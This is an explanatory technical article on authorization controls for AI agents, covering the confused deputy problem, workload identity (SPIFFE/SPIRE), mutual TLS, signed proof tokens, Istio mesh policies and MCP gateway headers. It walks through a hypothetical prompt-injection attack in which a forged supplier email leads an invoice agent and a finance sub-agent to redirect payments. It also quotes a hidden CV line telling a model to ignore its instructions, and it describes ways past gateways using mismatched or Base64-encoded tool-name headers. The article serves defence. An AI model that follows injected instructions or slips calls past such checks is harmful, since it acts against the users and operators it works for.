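# Workload identity, mutual TLS and signed delegation tokens as authorization controls for AI agents

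## The confused deputy problem and the path of an agent's call

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries out the tool calls the model returns. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function or service with given argument values, such as "send this text to this address". An agent that handles someone's mail or bills needs authority to act on them, which it holds as credentials (keys, passwords or tokens that other services accept). It also reads a lot of text written by strangers, some of whom are trying to steer it.

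Workload identity, mutual TLS and signed delegation tokens are ways to control an agent's authority from outside its own code. Workload identity gives a running program a name that other programs can verify. Mutual TLS is an encrypted connection on which both ends prove their identities, and a delegation token is a signed statement that one party may act for another within stated limits. Engineers developed these controls for ordinary software services. Security researchers disagree about how much they do for agents, largely because of the confused deputy problem, a kind of failure named in the 1980s.

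### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave it a "home files license", the right to write files in its own directory.

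SYSX also held BILL, the billing information file. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license and opened the file. The compiler then wrote debugging output over the billing records.

The obvious repairs all fail. Refusing file names in other directories would block people who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing names in SYSX would block anyone with proper access who might want output there, and the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing BILL would leave other sensitive files unprotected. Hardy pointed out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the license, which changed a permission but not the program.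 Meanwhile, the system's rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own license, and could not keep them apart. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by stating which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. A user without permission to write to BILL would have no capability for that file to give.

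The compiler was vulnerable because it had ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define in *Capability Myths Demolished* as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails based on the program's identity, not on anything it received for the task. The program therefore cannot tie an authority to the purpose for which it holds it. Miller and colleagues argue that removing ambient authority helps but does not guarantee protection, since a program that tries every credential it holds until one works is as easy to confuse as before.

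### Checking every access, and against whose authority

Thirteen years before Hardy's paper, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles that security engineers still cite. One is complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. The paper concludes that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check. Two other principles also matter here. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it, and under least privilege, each program runs with only the authority its job requires.

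Tymshare's operating system checked the request to open BILL against the compiler's authority, when it should have checked the user's. Complete mediation alone would therefore not have protected the billing file.

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization determines whether that party may do what it requests. Delegation, which Saltzer and Schroeder called propagation, occurs when one principal (any entity that can hold authorizations) with access to something grants another principal access to it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that people often confuse authentication with authorization. Knowing that a request came from a particular agent does not establish that the agent may perform this action on this person's behalf.

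These controls rely on digital signatures. A signer computes a signature from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key's holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority that others trust, that a given public key belongs to a given name. A program proves its name by presenting a certificate and showing that it holds the matching private key.

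A token is a piece of data, often signed, that a program sends with a request as evidence of who is asking or what they may do. A bearer token works for anyone who holds a copy, while a sender-constrained token works only with a private key tied to it.

A program has to choose and present signed authority, so that authority is not ambient. Miller and colleagues examined SPKI, an early scheme in which the authority to use a resource is itself a signed certificate, and judged it safer than file permissions. But they also found that SPKI had no specific provision for securely binding a certificate to the message it came with, so the receiver could not determine the sender's purpose. The same problem can arise with any token an agent carries, because a valid token may have nothing to do with the request it accompanies.

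Zero trust applies these ideas to company networks. Many organisations used to defend the edge of the network and give anyone who had logged in broad access to what lay inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards institute NIST, instead requires requests from inside the network to meet the same security requirements as those from outside. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point on the request's path applies the decision. The model's "subjects" include applications and other non-human entities as well as people, so an agent fits the model.

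The document does not make clear how often access decisions happen. Its definition of zero trust refers to "per-request" decisions, but the third of its seven tenets grants access "per-session" and allows that trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently". The difference may be small for an employee with a browser, but it is large for an agent, which can read a harmless file and make a ruinous payment within one session.

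### Ana's invoices

Prompt injection is text in content an agent reads that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV, and the model may act on it. He contrasts this with SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can properly fix SQL injection with queries that keep the command and the data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts what comes next from all the text in front of it, whoever wrote each part. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He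 advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

Suppose Ana asks an invoice agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox. The agent fetches her mail, which includes a message from an attacker posing as a supplier. The attacker claims that the supplier has changed banks and that its payout account needs updating before the next payment run. The agent's model produces the summary, but it also proposes a handoff asking a finance sub-agent, which specialises in payments, to change the supplier's account to the new number. The sub-agent holds a valid credential for the company's payments service. Its own model turns the handoff into a tool call with two arguments, the supplier and the new account number. The service makes the change, and the next genuine payment goes to the attacker.

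Nobody has stolen or forged anything. Every program in the chain is the one it claims to be, so a review of the credentials alone would find them in order. The handoff also removes the most useful fact, which is where the instruction came from. The sub-agent receives an instruction from another agent, with no sign that it began as a sentence in an outsider's email. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a low-privilege agent retrieves untrusted content, summarises it and forwards it to an agent with more power. Surapani and colleagues describe the resulting action as authenticated but detached in meaning from what the user originally authorized.

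The call that changes the account can pass through five places where a check might stop it.

1. Framework dispatch. The framework is the library that runs the agent's loop, and dispatch is the moment when it takes a tool call from the model's output and runs the matching function. A check here has the tool's name and both argument values. It can also have the conversation so far, although for the sub-agent that means the handoff and not the email, unless the invoice agent's framework passes the history along. The check usually runs in the same process as the agent, so a compromise of the agent's code can reach it.

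2. A local proxy. This is a separate process beside the agent that carries its network traffic. It can prove the agent's workload identity to the other end, and it can refuse connections to services the agent has no business with. The finance sub-agent does have business with the payments service. A tool that runs inside the agent's own process and never touches the network does not pass the proxy at all.

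3. A gateway. Companies put a gateway in front of many services at once, so that one policy covers every agent. It can read a token that names Ana as the person behind the request, and if it understands the tool protocol it can read the arguments too. It does not have Ana's original request unless something upstream sends it.

4. The tool server. This program offers the payments functions to agents and translates each tool call into a request to the payments service. It can know what the arguments mean. If it makes that request with its own credential, one that covers every supplier, it becomes a deputy in exactly Hardy's sense.

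5. The resource, here the payments service itself. It holds the supplier records, so it can compare the new account number with the old one or demand a second person's approval. Every route to the records ends here, including any that avoids the other four places. About the reason for the call, it has only what the request and the credential carry.

Each of the five can serve as an enforcement point, and one decision point can serve them all. The location of the last check matters because an enforcement point cannot apply policy to traffic that has already passed it. Rose and colleagues compare the space behind it to an airport departure area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted. They want that space to be as small as possible, which argues for checks close to the resource. But the most evidence about why a call is being made is available near the model that proposed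 it, and some is lost at each step towards the resource unless someone deliberately passes it on. Much of the argument over agent authorization comes from this mismatch between where checks are best placed and where the evidence is.

### How an agent differs from a compiler

Hardy's compiler failed because of one input, a file name supplied where a file name was expected. His remedy relied on the program's own code to choose the right capability for each operation. The routine that writes statistics uses the capability for STAT, and the routine that writes debugging output uses the one from the user. In an agent, the model selects the tool and fills in its arguments, and the attacker's text is among the model's inputs. Giving the finance sub-agent an explicit capability instead of ambient permission narrows what it can do, but does not ensure that it uses the capability for what Ana wanted.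 Surapani and colleagues conclude that a model's output should be an input to the authorization decision and never the decision itself, which seems right.

The attacker has moved as well. At Tymshare the person who misused the compiler was the person who ran it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) keeps to that arrangement in its definition. Write $R$ for the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when

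$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R,$$

and the agent uses its own permission to serve the user. The example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries, which the employee may not see, from an agent with administrative access to the HR database. The remedy follows directly: check the request against the user's permissions.

That remedy stops the invoice attack if Ana is a clerk with no right to change payout accounts. If she runs accounts payable, the pair (Ana, payments service) is in $R$, so the check passes and the attacker gets the money. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a wider definition that covers both cases, in which injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. This definition is more useful for agents because the party who lacks the authority is often whoever wrote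 a document, not the user. It is also much harder to enforce because a table of permissions does not record what Ana intended.

*Delegation Without Trust* lists some related threats separately, and a control may work well against one of them without protecting Ana at all. In token theft, an attacker copies a bearer token from an agent or tool and replays it from somewhere else. In sub-agent compromise, the attacker takes over a sub-agent or one of its tools, and the damage extends as far as the authority others have delegated to it.

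Authority in the agent case also has more than two sources. Surapani and colleagues describe five layers: the human user, the operator who deploys the agent and sets its policy, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools and services at the end. A user may ask for something the operator forbids, and an operator may expose tools that a particular user has no right to use. The tools and services layer has two roles. Ana's inbox, for example, is both a resource that needs protection and the source of the attacker's text. The review therefore uses two graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from, and argues that a decision on a tool call needs both. In the invoice case, the first graph may show nothing wrong even though the second traces the content to an outsider's email. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, adds that broad or long-lived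 permissions increase the danger, because a small deviation in what the model takes to be its instructions can then become a transaction.

Proposals for dealing with this take several approaches. One treats agents as ordinary workloads, for which companies' existing identity infrastructure is enough. AIMS, a draft standard for agent authentication, starts from the same premise but, according to Surapani and colleagues, also requires preserving the user's context. Others worry most about the finance sub-agent's standing credential and argue that authority must shrink at each hop, so that a request for a summary could never reach the payments service with write access. A third group wants each call to be judged on its actual arguments. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) makes this point in its title, since a capability gate decides in advance which tools an agent can see. Still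 others hold that authorization must take the origin of the data into account. David C relays a simple version of this from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. Under that rule, an agent reading mail from outside the company could not reach the payments service, whatever Ana herself is allowed to do.

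## Agents as workloads: issued identity and mutual TLS

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest statement of the view that agents are ordinary workloads. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and its six authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They argue that an agent needs what any networked service needs: a name, a credential that proves the name, and a way to obtain permission. Existing standards already supply most of this, so the draft defines no new protocol and instead combines those standards into a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). In this model, authorization depends on authentication, which depends on credentials and identifiers.

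Kasselman and colleagues published revision 03 in July 2026. By 9 September the IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), had adopted it under the new name draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Kasselman co-chairs that group. Adoption makes the text the group's starting point, but it remains a draft. Revision 03 was intended only for "informational" status, which is weaker than a standard's.

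In *Assembly Required*, an essay on how the draft came about, Lombardo says the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. New proposals for agent identity kept starting from first principles and reinventing token formats the industry already had. Older protocols have been attacked and repaired for years, which is a good argument for reusing them even for someone who doubts that agents are much like other services.

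Lombardo also lists what sets agents apart: an agent chooses its tools as it runs, a single task often crosses several trust domains (sets of workloads whose identities come from one root authority), most instances live for seconds or minutes, and an agent with poorly bound credentials amounts to a privileged insider with no audit trail. The first of these is a problem for the thesis. An ordinary billing program does the same few things every day, so its name gives a payments service a fair guide to what it will request. An agent's name is a much weaker guide, because its next request depends on the text it has just read.

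The working group worried more about which programs the thesis covers. The IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records the chair, Justin Richer, asking what "When your agent looks like a workload" would mean in practice. According to the IETF's notes of the July meeting, one participant withheld support because the draft conflated definitions. Another doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether something with only a client ID and a secret counts as one. Yaron Sheffer supported the work in a June review but thought the model suited software that a company builds and runs itself much better than agents it buys or rents. Bu (2026) quotes his review in a reply on the group's mailing list.

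### Rules for credentials

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity. An API key is a long random string that a program sends with each request. It is a bearer credential that is easily copied from a log or a configuration file, and it doesn't establish which program is presenting it. It also tends to stay valid for a long time and is hard to replace.

The draft also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials or to any others the agent needs to reach tools. If a key is in the model's context, an attacker's text can cause the model to print it or put it in an outgoing message. Sheffer had asked for this rule in his review, where he called the model the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection. He wanted the architecture to mandate the separation instead of leaving it to implementers. In an agent that complies, the model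 produces only the tool call, with arguments such as a supplier's name and an account number. Ordinary code outside the model then opens the connection and does any signing.

Kasselman and colleagues write that the rule prevents the model from "using" credentials as well as from disclosing them, which is too strong a claim. A model can't disclose a key that was never in its context, but it can still propose a call. If the surrounding code runs every proposal, the model is in effect using the key. In Ana's case, the supplier's money can go to the attacker even if the finance sub-agent's model never sees a credential. Bu suggested a stricter arrangement, in which the component that holds the keys takes a constrained request from the model and can reject it independently. That would help if the component had some basis for rejecting the call, but the credential doesn't provide one.

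### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue an identity

An agent that starts without a stored secret has to get a credential from an issuer, which has to establish which program is asking. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) describes how container and cloud platforms identify workloads and issue them credentials, so that workloads don't manage long-lived secrets themselves. Kasselman and colleagues single out SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for workload names and credentials, as widely deployed and mature. SPIRE is the software that most directly implements it.

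A SPIFFE ID is a URI made of a trust domain and a path, such as `spiffe://corp.example/agents/invoice` for the invoice agent. The agent proves its identity with an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), usually an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use, that contains the SPIFFE ID.

SPIRE has a central server, which holds the trust domain's signing key, and a process on each machine. SPIRE calls this process an agent, but it involves no language model, so "node process" is a clearer name. If the company runs the invoice agent on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, the invoice agent gets its identity as follows.

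1. Registration. An administrator records on the server that a program in the Kubernetes namespace `finance`, under the service account `invoice-agent`, should receive the ID above. A namespace is a named division of the cluster, and a service account is a name that Kubernetes gives to software. SPIRE calls these conditions selectors, and a program must match all of them.

2. Node attestation. When a machine joins, its node process contacts the server with evidence of which machine it is, such as a document signed by the cloud provider or a token from Kubernetes. The server verifies the evidence and issues the node process its own identity. It then sends the node process only the registrations that apply to that machine.

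3. Workload attestation. The invoice agent starts and asks the node process for an identity over a local socket. It presents no password. The node process asks the operating system's kernel which process is at the other end of the socket, then asks Kubernetes which container that process belongs to. This gives it the namespace and service account to compare with the selectors.

4. Issue. The node process generates a private key on the machine and sends the server a request to certify the matching public key. The agent receives the private key, the signed SVID and a trust bundle, which is the set of root certificates it needs to check other workloads. By default the SVID lasts one hour.

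5. Rotation. About halfway through that hour, the node process obtains a new SVID with a new key and passes both to the agent, which doesn't have to restart.

Short lifetimes remove much of the need for revocation. With these defaults, someone who copies the invoice agent's key and certificate can use them for 30 to 60 minutes, because the current certificate always has at least half its life left. But if an intruder can still run code inside the agent's container, the node process will keep issuing that code fresh credentials, because it matches the same selectors as the agent.

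Attestation also does not detect injected instructions, a limit that matters more for agents than for other services. Kasselman and colleagues describe issue and renewal as the moment to assess an agent's "posture". The signals they name include hardware evidence and measurements of the software, its supply chain and its configuration, but none covers what the model has read. After the invoice agent fetches the attacker's email, its namespace, service account and code are unchanged, so the next renewal succeeds, as it should under the rules. Sheffer proposed adding a fresh attestation to individual messages in high-risk settings, which would catch altered software sooner but still miss an injected instruction.

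He also noted that the draft didn't describe what happens when an agent is retired. Its credential can stop renewing, but an investigator may need to look up its identifier long afterwards. The July revision still describes only two phases, initial provisioning and renewal.

### The mutual TLS handshake

Two workloads with SVIDs can authenticate each other through mutual TLS, whereas a browser normally checks a bank's certificate without presenting one of its own. Suppose the invoice agent (the client) connects to the finance sub-agent (the server, `spiffe://corp.example/agents/finance`) to deliver its handoff. A full handshake in TLS 1.3, the current version, goes like this.

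1. The client sends a random value, a list of the algorithms it supports and a fresh public value $g^x$, keeping $x$ secret.

2. The server replies with its own random value and $g^y$, keeping $y$ secret. Each side can now compute $g^{xy}$, which an eavesdropper who saw both messages cannot. They derive encryption keys from it and encrypt everything that follows.

3. The server asks for the client's certificate and sends its own SVID. It then signs a hash of the conversation so far with the SVID's private key:

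$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(\text{label} \,\|\, H(m_1, m_2, \dots, m_k)\big)$$

Here $m_1$ to $m_k$ are the handshake messages up to and including the server's certificate, and the label marks the signature as the server's. The server ends its part of the handshake with a "Finished" message, a checksum of the conversation that only someone with the shared secret could compute.

4. The client checks that the certificate leads back to a root in its trust bundle and has not expired, that the SPIFFE ID is the one it meant to reach, and that the signature and checksum are correct.

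5. The client sends its own SVID, its own signature over the now longer conversation and its own Finished message.

6. The server makes the same checks on the client. It then compares `spiffe://corp.example/agents/invoice` with its list of workloads that may connect.

An attacker who has only a copy of the public certificate can't produce the signature, which requires the private key. A recording of an old handshake doesn't help either, because the signature covers $g^x$ and $g^y$, and both sides choose new values for each handshake.

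A completed handshake proves that the workload at the other end holds the private key for a certificate that corp.example's authority issued under a particular name. It also gives the two sides a channel that others can't read or alter. An intruder on the company network therefore can't pose as the invoice agent and send the finance sub-agent a forged handoff. The payments service can use the verified name too, by refusing all connections from the invoice agent, which has no business there. (Companies often write such rules into the network's proxies.)

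The handshake does not establish which user the agent is working for, what the task is, or whose text prompted the request. The invoice agent presents the same SVID whether it is working for Ana or a colleague, and whether or not it has read the attacker's email. Every handshake in the invoice attack therefore succeeds, having correctly verified the identities presented.

If the payments service grants access based on the name alone, it also recreates the ambient authority that caused trouble at Tymshare. The identity belongs to the connection, so it applies to every request on that connection, whatever the reason for the request. The check happens only when the connection opens. A connection can stay open after its certificate expires unless one side closes it, and TLS 1.3 lets two parties resume an earlier session without exchanging certificates again. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to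 be suspicious of remembered checks applies here, particularly if an agent keeps one connection open through many unrelated tasks.

For some calls, a verified name is enough. Sheffer described the simplest case, in which the receiving service authenticates the calling workload and decides locally whether to allow the call, with one round trip and no further infrastructure. He wanted the draft to make this the baseline for calls within one trust domain that involve no delegation, and to add OAuth (a standard framework for delegated permission) only where a call has to convey a user's authority. A nightly job that fetches exchange rates fits the baseline, but a change to a supplier's account on Ana's behalf would need OAuth to convey her authority.

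### How much software should share one name

Kasselman and colleagues require that each agent have exactly one identifier, but operators still have to decide what counts as one agent. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software executing for a specific purpose, which may have several running instances. Fifty copies of the invoice agent, serving hundreds of people, can therefore share one identifier.

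One identity per deployment is the easiest arrangement to run. SPIRE's selectors fit it naturally, and policies stay short. But a log entry that names only the invoice agent doesn't show which copy of the agent made a request or for whom. If one conversation goes wrong and an operator blocks the identity, every user loses the service.

Giving each agent its own identity lets the payments service admit the finance sub-agent and refuse the invoice agent, but in practice the service may not be able to tell them apart. At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the orchestrator, the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from the orchestrator. Another participant asked how they could share a credential that requires proof of a private key. They may be able to do so without copying the key. If a framework runs its sub-agents as functions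 inside one process, the kernel reports one process, SPIRE finds one set of selectors, and every sub-agent can use the same SVID. Registering a second name for that process does little to separate them, because code anywhere in the process can use both keys. Agents that need separate identities have to run in separate processes, and preferably in separate containers.

An operator could issue a separate identity for each session, such as `spiffe://corp.example/agents/invoice/session-4821`. The operator could then trace a log entry to one conversation and stop only that conversation. But these identities are hard to attest, because neither the kernel nor Kubernetes can confirm that session 4821 belongs to Ana. The program that started the session has to assert it, so the identity is only as reliable as that program. The operator also has to issue identities quickly enough for sessions that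 may last a few seconds. Administrators can't list future sessions in a policy, so they would probably write a single rule covering all names that begin with `/agents/invoice/`, which would again give every session the same permissions.

It seems better to issue one identity per agent and record the user and session in a separate token, so that attestation only has to confirm what the platform can observe. Per-session names are still useful for investigation, but they don't prevent Ana's loss, because the agent reads the attacker's message in her own session.

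### Identity across a proxy

Mutual TLS authenticates the two ends of a single connection, but an agent's request often crosses several. Many gateways and load balancers have to read a request to route it or apply policy, so they end the encrypted connection and open another.

Suppose a gateway stands between the finance sub-agent and the payments service. The sub-agent proves its name to the gateway. The gateway doesn't have the sub-agent's private key, so it signs the second handshake with its own, and the payments service verifies the gateway's name. The gateway can add a header that names the original caller, but the service has to trust that the header is accurate. Anyone who takes over the gateway can therefore claim to be any agent in the company.

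WIMSE addresses this by putting the proof in the message, where it can pass through proxies. The IETF's draft on HTTP signatures includes separate TLS hops and a lack of certificate infrastructure among its reasons to authenticate this way. The workload first obtains a Workload Identity Token (WIT), a signed token that ties its identifier to a public key. It must separately prove that it holds the matching private key, as the IETF's credentials draft explains. WIMSE offers two ways to do so.

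The first is a Workload Proof Token. The agent uses its private key to sign a small token that contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the WIT, and sends it in a header. The format isn't tied to HTTP, so it could also work with message queues. The second is an HTTP message signature, in which the agent signs parts of the request itself. Kasselman and colleagues say the signed parts must include the method, the path and query, a digest of the content and the WIT.

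The choice between signed requests and proof tokens matters if the gateway is hostile. A gateway that replaced the account number in a signed request would change the digest and invalidate the signature. None of the proof token fields that Kasselman and colleagues list covers the request's content, so a proof token might remain valid after the same change.

Proof tokens and signed requests both carry a risk of replay. A TLS signature covers values that belong to one connection, but these aren't tied to any connection, so someone who captures one at a compromised gateway or in a debugging log may be able to send it again. Repeating a payment request sends the money twice, though repeating a change of payout account does little.

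Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes, a named audience, checks on unique identifiers, and binding the proof to a particular request or transaction. To check identifiers, the payments service has to store each one it has accepted until the proof expires, and if the service runs as several copies, they all have to share that record. The path and query that the agent signs don't include the server's name, so a request meant for a test server could be valid on the real one unless the signature also covers the destination. At the July meeting, Sheffer presented a version of the HTTP-signature draft that includes the audience in the signature, so that it stays intact when proxies rewrite addresses. That version also copies a random value from the request into a signed response, so that nobody can pass off the response to one request as the answer to another.

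A JWT-SVID, the SPIFFE credential that many programs send in a header, does not give this protection. It still identifies the agent after passing through a proxy, but because it is a bearer credential, anyone who steals it can use it until it expires.

The WIMSE methods are also newer than the rest of the stack. In July 2026 the IETF's *Welcome and Chair Updates* (2026) listed the credentials draft in last call, the final round of comments within the group, and the proof-token draft at revision 01. By early September the group's mailing list, archived by the IETF (2026), showed the HTTP-signature draft in last call and the proof-token draft at revision 02. Lombardo describes every component of AIMS as an existing standard, a mature draft or a specification already in production, which somewhat overstates the maturity of proof tokens.

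Proof in the message restores the name of the workload that sent it, but not the names of workloads earlier in the chain. An earlier IETF protocol draft allows workload A to call B over mutual TLS while B authenticates to C at the application level. C then has proof of B's identity but not A's. In the invoice attack, the payments service would receive the finance sub-agent's valid signature over a request containing the attacker's account number, but no proof that the invoice agent or Ana was involved. However, a proof token can include the hash of another token, such as one that describes the transaction and the user behind it. The sub-agent's signature then covers that token too, and the payments service can check who delegated what before it changes the account.

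## Policy in the network path: service meshes, sidecars and gateways

The payments service could check callers' names in its own code, but a company with hundreds of services would have to write and maintain that check hundreds of times. A service mesh moves the check into proxies that carry the traffic between services. The proxies hold the certificates, perform the mutual TLS handshakes and apply the operator's rules, while the services send and receive ordinary HTTP. Istio is a widely used open-source mesh for Kubernetes.

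### How traffic reaches a proxy

Kubernetes runs containers in small groups called pods, and the containers in a pod share a network address. In Istio's older design, each pod gets its own proxy container, called a sidecar. Application teams have little to do because Kubernetes can add the sidecars automatically. In Red Hat's 2026 guide to running its version of Istio with SPIRE, an administrator labels a namespace, and Kubernetes then adds a proxy to each new pod there. When the invoice agent opens a connection to the company's invoice service, network rules in the agent's pod redirect it to the agent's sidecar. That sidecar completes the handshake with the invoice service's sidecar, which applies the policy and forwards the request to the service.

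Istio's newer design, ambient mode, splits the work between two kinds of proxy. Each machine runs one proxy called ztunnel, which all its pods share. According to Red Hat's *Istio ambient mode*, a network plugin redirects traffic to ztunnel without changing the pods. Ztunnel encrypts connections, verifies names and controls which workloads may connect, but it doesn't interpret HTTP. To enforce rules about HTTP requests, an operator adds a waypoint, a separate proxy that serves a whole namespace or a chosen set of services.

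In both designs, the proxy at the receiving end enforces the policy, so an intruder who takes over the invoice agent can't bypass the payments service's rules by tampering with the agent's own proxy.

### A rule for the invoice agent

Istio builds a workload's name from its trust domain, namespace and service account, so the invoice agent is `corp.example/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent`. Suppose the invoice service offers each invoice at an address such as `/invoices/1042`. This policy lets the agent read invoices:

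```yaml
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: AuthorizationPolicy
metadata:
  name: read-invoices
  namespace: finance
spec:
  targetRefs:
  - group: ""
    kind: Service
    name: invoices
  action: ALLOW
  rules:
  - from:
    - source:
        principals: ["corp.example/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent"]
    to:
    - operation:
        methods: ["GET"]
        paths: ["/invoices/*"]
```

The target reference attaches the policy to the invoice service. That service must use a waypoint, because the rule matches on an HTTP method and a path. The agent can fetch an invoice, but the waypoint rejects any POST or DELETE from it and all requests from other callers.

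Nothing in the file mentions refusal. It follows from the order in which Istio evaluates policies, which Istio's *Authorization Policy* sets out in five steps:

1. If a CUSTOM policy matches the request, ask an external service, and deny the request if the answer is no.
2. If any DENY policy matches, deny the request.
3. If the workload has no ALLOW policies, allow the request.
4. If any ALLOW policy matches, allow the request.
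5. Otherwise, deny the request.

A service with no policies accepts every request at step 3. Once an operator adds an ALLOW policy, step 3 no longer applies, and every request that matches no ALLOW policy reaches step 5. This reverses the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, because a service is open until somebody writes a policy for it, and deleting its last ALLOW policy opens it again.

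The policy above protects only the invoice service, so it also doesn't limit where else the agent can go. To confine the agent to reading invoices, the operator needs to deny requests by default everywhere. Ambient Mesh's *Authorization policies with ztunnel* recommends doing this with a policy that has an empty specification. Istio treats this as an ALLOW policy with no rules, which no request can match, so it refuses any request that no other ALLOW rule matches. In Istio's root namespace, the policy covers every namespace. The waypoints need a similar policy, and the operator then has to write an ALLOW rule for each legitimate connection.

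Adding a waypoint also means that the ztunnel in front of the invoice service verifies the waypoint's name instead of the invoice agent's, because a waypoint doesn't impersonate the original caller. Istio's *Use Layer 4 security policy* therefore advises operators to put rules about callers on the waypoint. A second policy at ztunnel can then require traffic from inside the mesh to arrive through the waypoint, which blocks direct connections from the mesh to the service.

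### Connections and requests

Ztunnel can match a caller's name, namespace and IP address, and the destination port. A waypoint can also match the method, path and headers of each request, and claims in a signed token, such as who issued it or which user it names. Alibaba Cloud's *Authorization Policy* gives an example policy that admits a named workload only for certain methods and paths, and only with a token from a particular issuer.

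In Ana's case, a connection rule can keep the invoice agent away from the payments service, but it can't stop the attack, because the invoice agent passes the attacker's request to the finance sub-agent, which may connect. If the payments service has separate addresses for making payments and changing a supplier's account, a request rule at the waypoint can allow the sub-agent to use only the first. That would prevent the loss, provided that changing accounts is not part of the sub-agent's job. If it is, the waypoint would treat the attacker's account number the same as a real one.

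For decisions that need more information, Istio's CUSTOM policies use a policy engine, a separate program that evaluates rules. OPA (Open Policy Agent) and Cedar are two common ones. The proxy sends the engine a description of the request and holds the request until the engine returns a decision. In zero-trust terms, the engine is the policy decision point and the proxy is the enforcement point. A request that the engine approves still has to pass the DENY and ALLOW steps. The engine can check records that the mesh doesn't have, such as a list of suppliers' verified bank accounts, so it could reject the attacker's account number if the description included it. A description with only the method, path and caller doesn't include that number.

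### Many tools behind one address

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which largely removes the distinctions that path rules rely on. An MCP server lists its tools and runs them on request. Over HTTP, a client sends each request as a POST to a single address, such as `/mcp`, with the tool's name and arguments in the JSON body. If the company's finance tools server offers `get_invoice` and `update_payout_account`, a rule based on methods and paths cannot tell calls to the two apart.

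Until this summer, a proxy had to hold each request and parse its body to find out which tool the agent was calling. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* says that serious MCP gateways did this, while rate limiters and firewalls that couldn't parse the format couldn't distinguish one operation from another. (Tigera sells such a gateway.) An operator could also put the payment tools on a separate server with its own name, so that ordinary mesh rules could protect them. This is still sensible, but each group of tools that needs different permissions must have its own server.

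The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 exposes the method and tool name in headers. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the sub-agent's call to change the supplier's account to include `update_payout_account` in the `Mcp-Name` header. The `Mcp-Method` header marks the request as a tool call, and a third header gives the protocol version. The body still contains the same information, and a server that processes the body must reject the request if the headers and body don't match. Otherwise, a hostile client could put `get_invoice` in the header to pass the gateway's check and `update_payout_account` in the body for the server to run.

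Guidance is less clear on how far a gateway should rely on these headers. Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026) says gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly". The proposal that introduced the headers, Model Context Protocol's *2243 http standardization*, forbids treating their values as trusted input for security-sensitive decisions, because a language model or a malicious client may have influenced them. Tigera's advice is a reasonable way to reconcile the two. A gateway can refuse a call based on the header alone, since a refusal lets nothing through, but it should read the body before allowing a sensitive call. Allowing a call based on the header is safe only if the server behind the gateway compares the header with the body.

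The protocol lets clients encode tool names in Base64, a way of writing arbitrary data in plain characters, when a name contains characters that headers can't carry. A gateway that refuses calls by comparing the raw header with a list of forbidden tools could miss an encoded name, which the server would then decode and accept. The specification requires gateways to decode these values before inspecting them. A list of permitted tools is safer because the gateway refuses any name it doesn't recognise.

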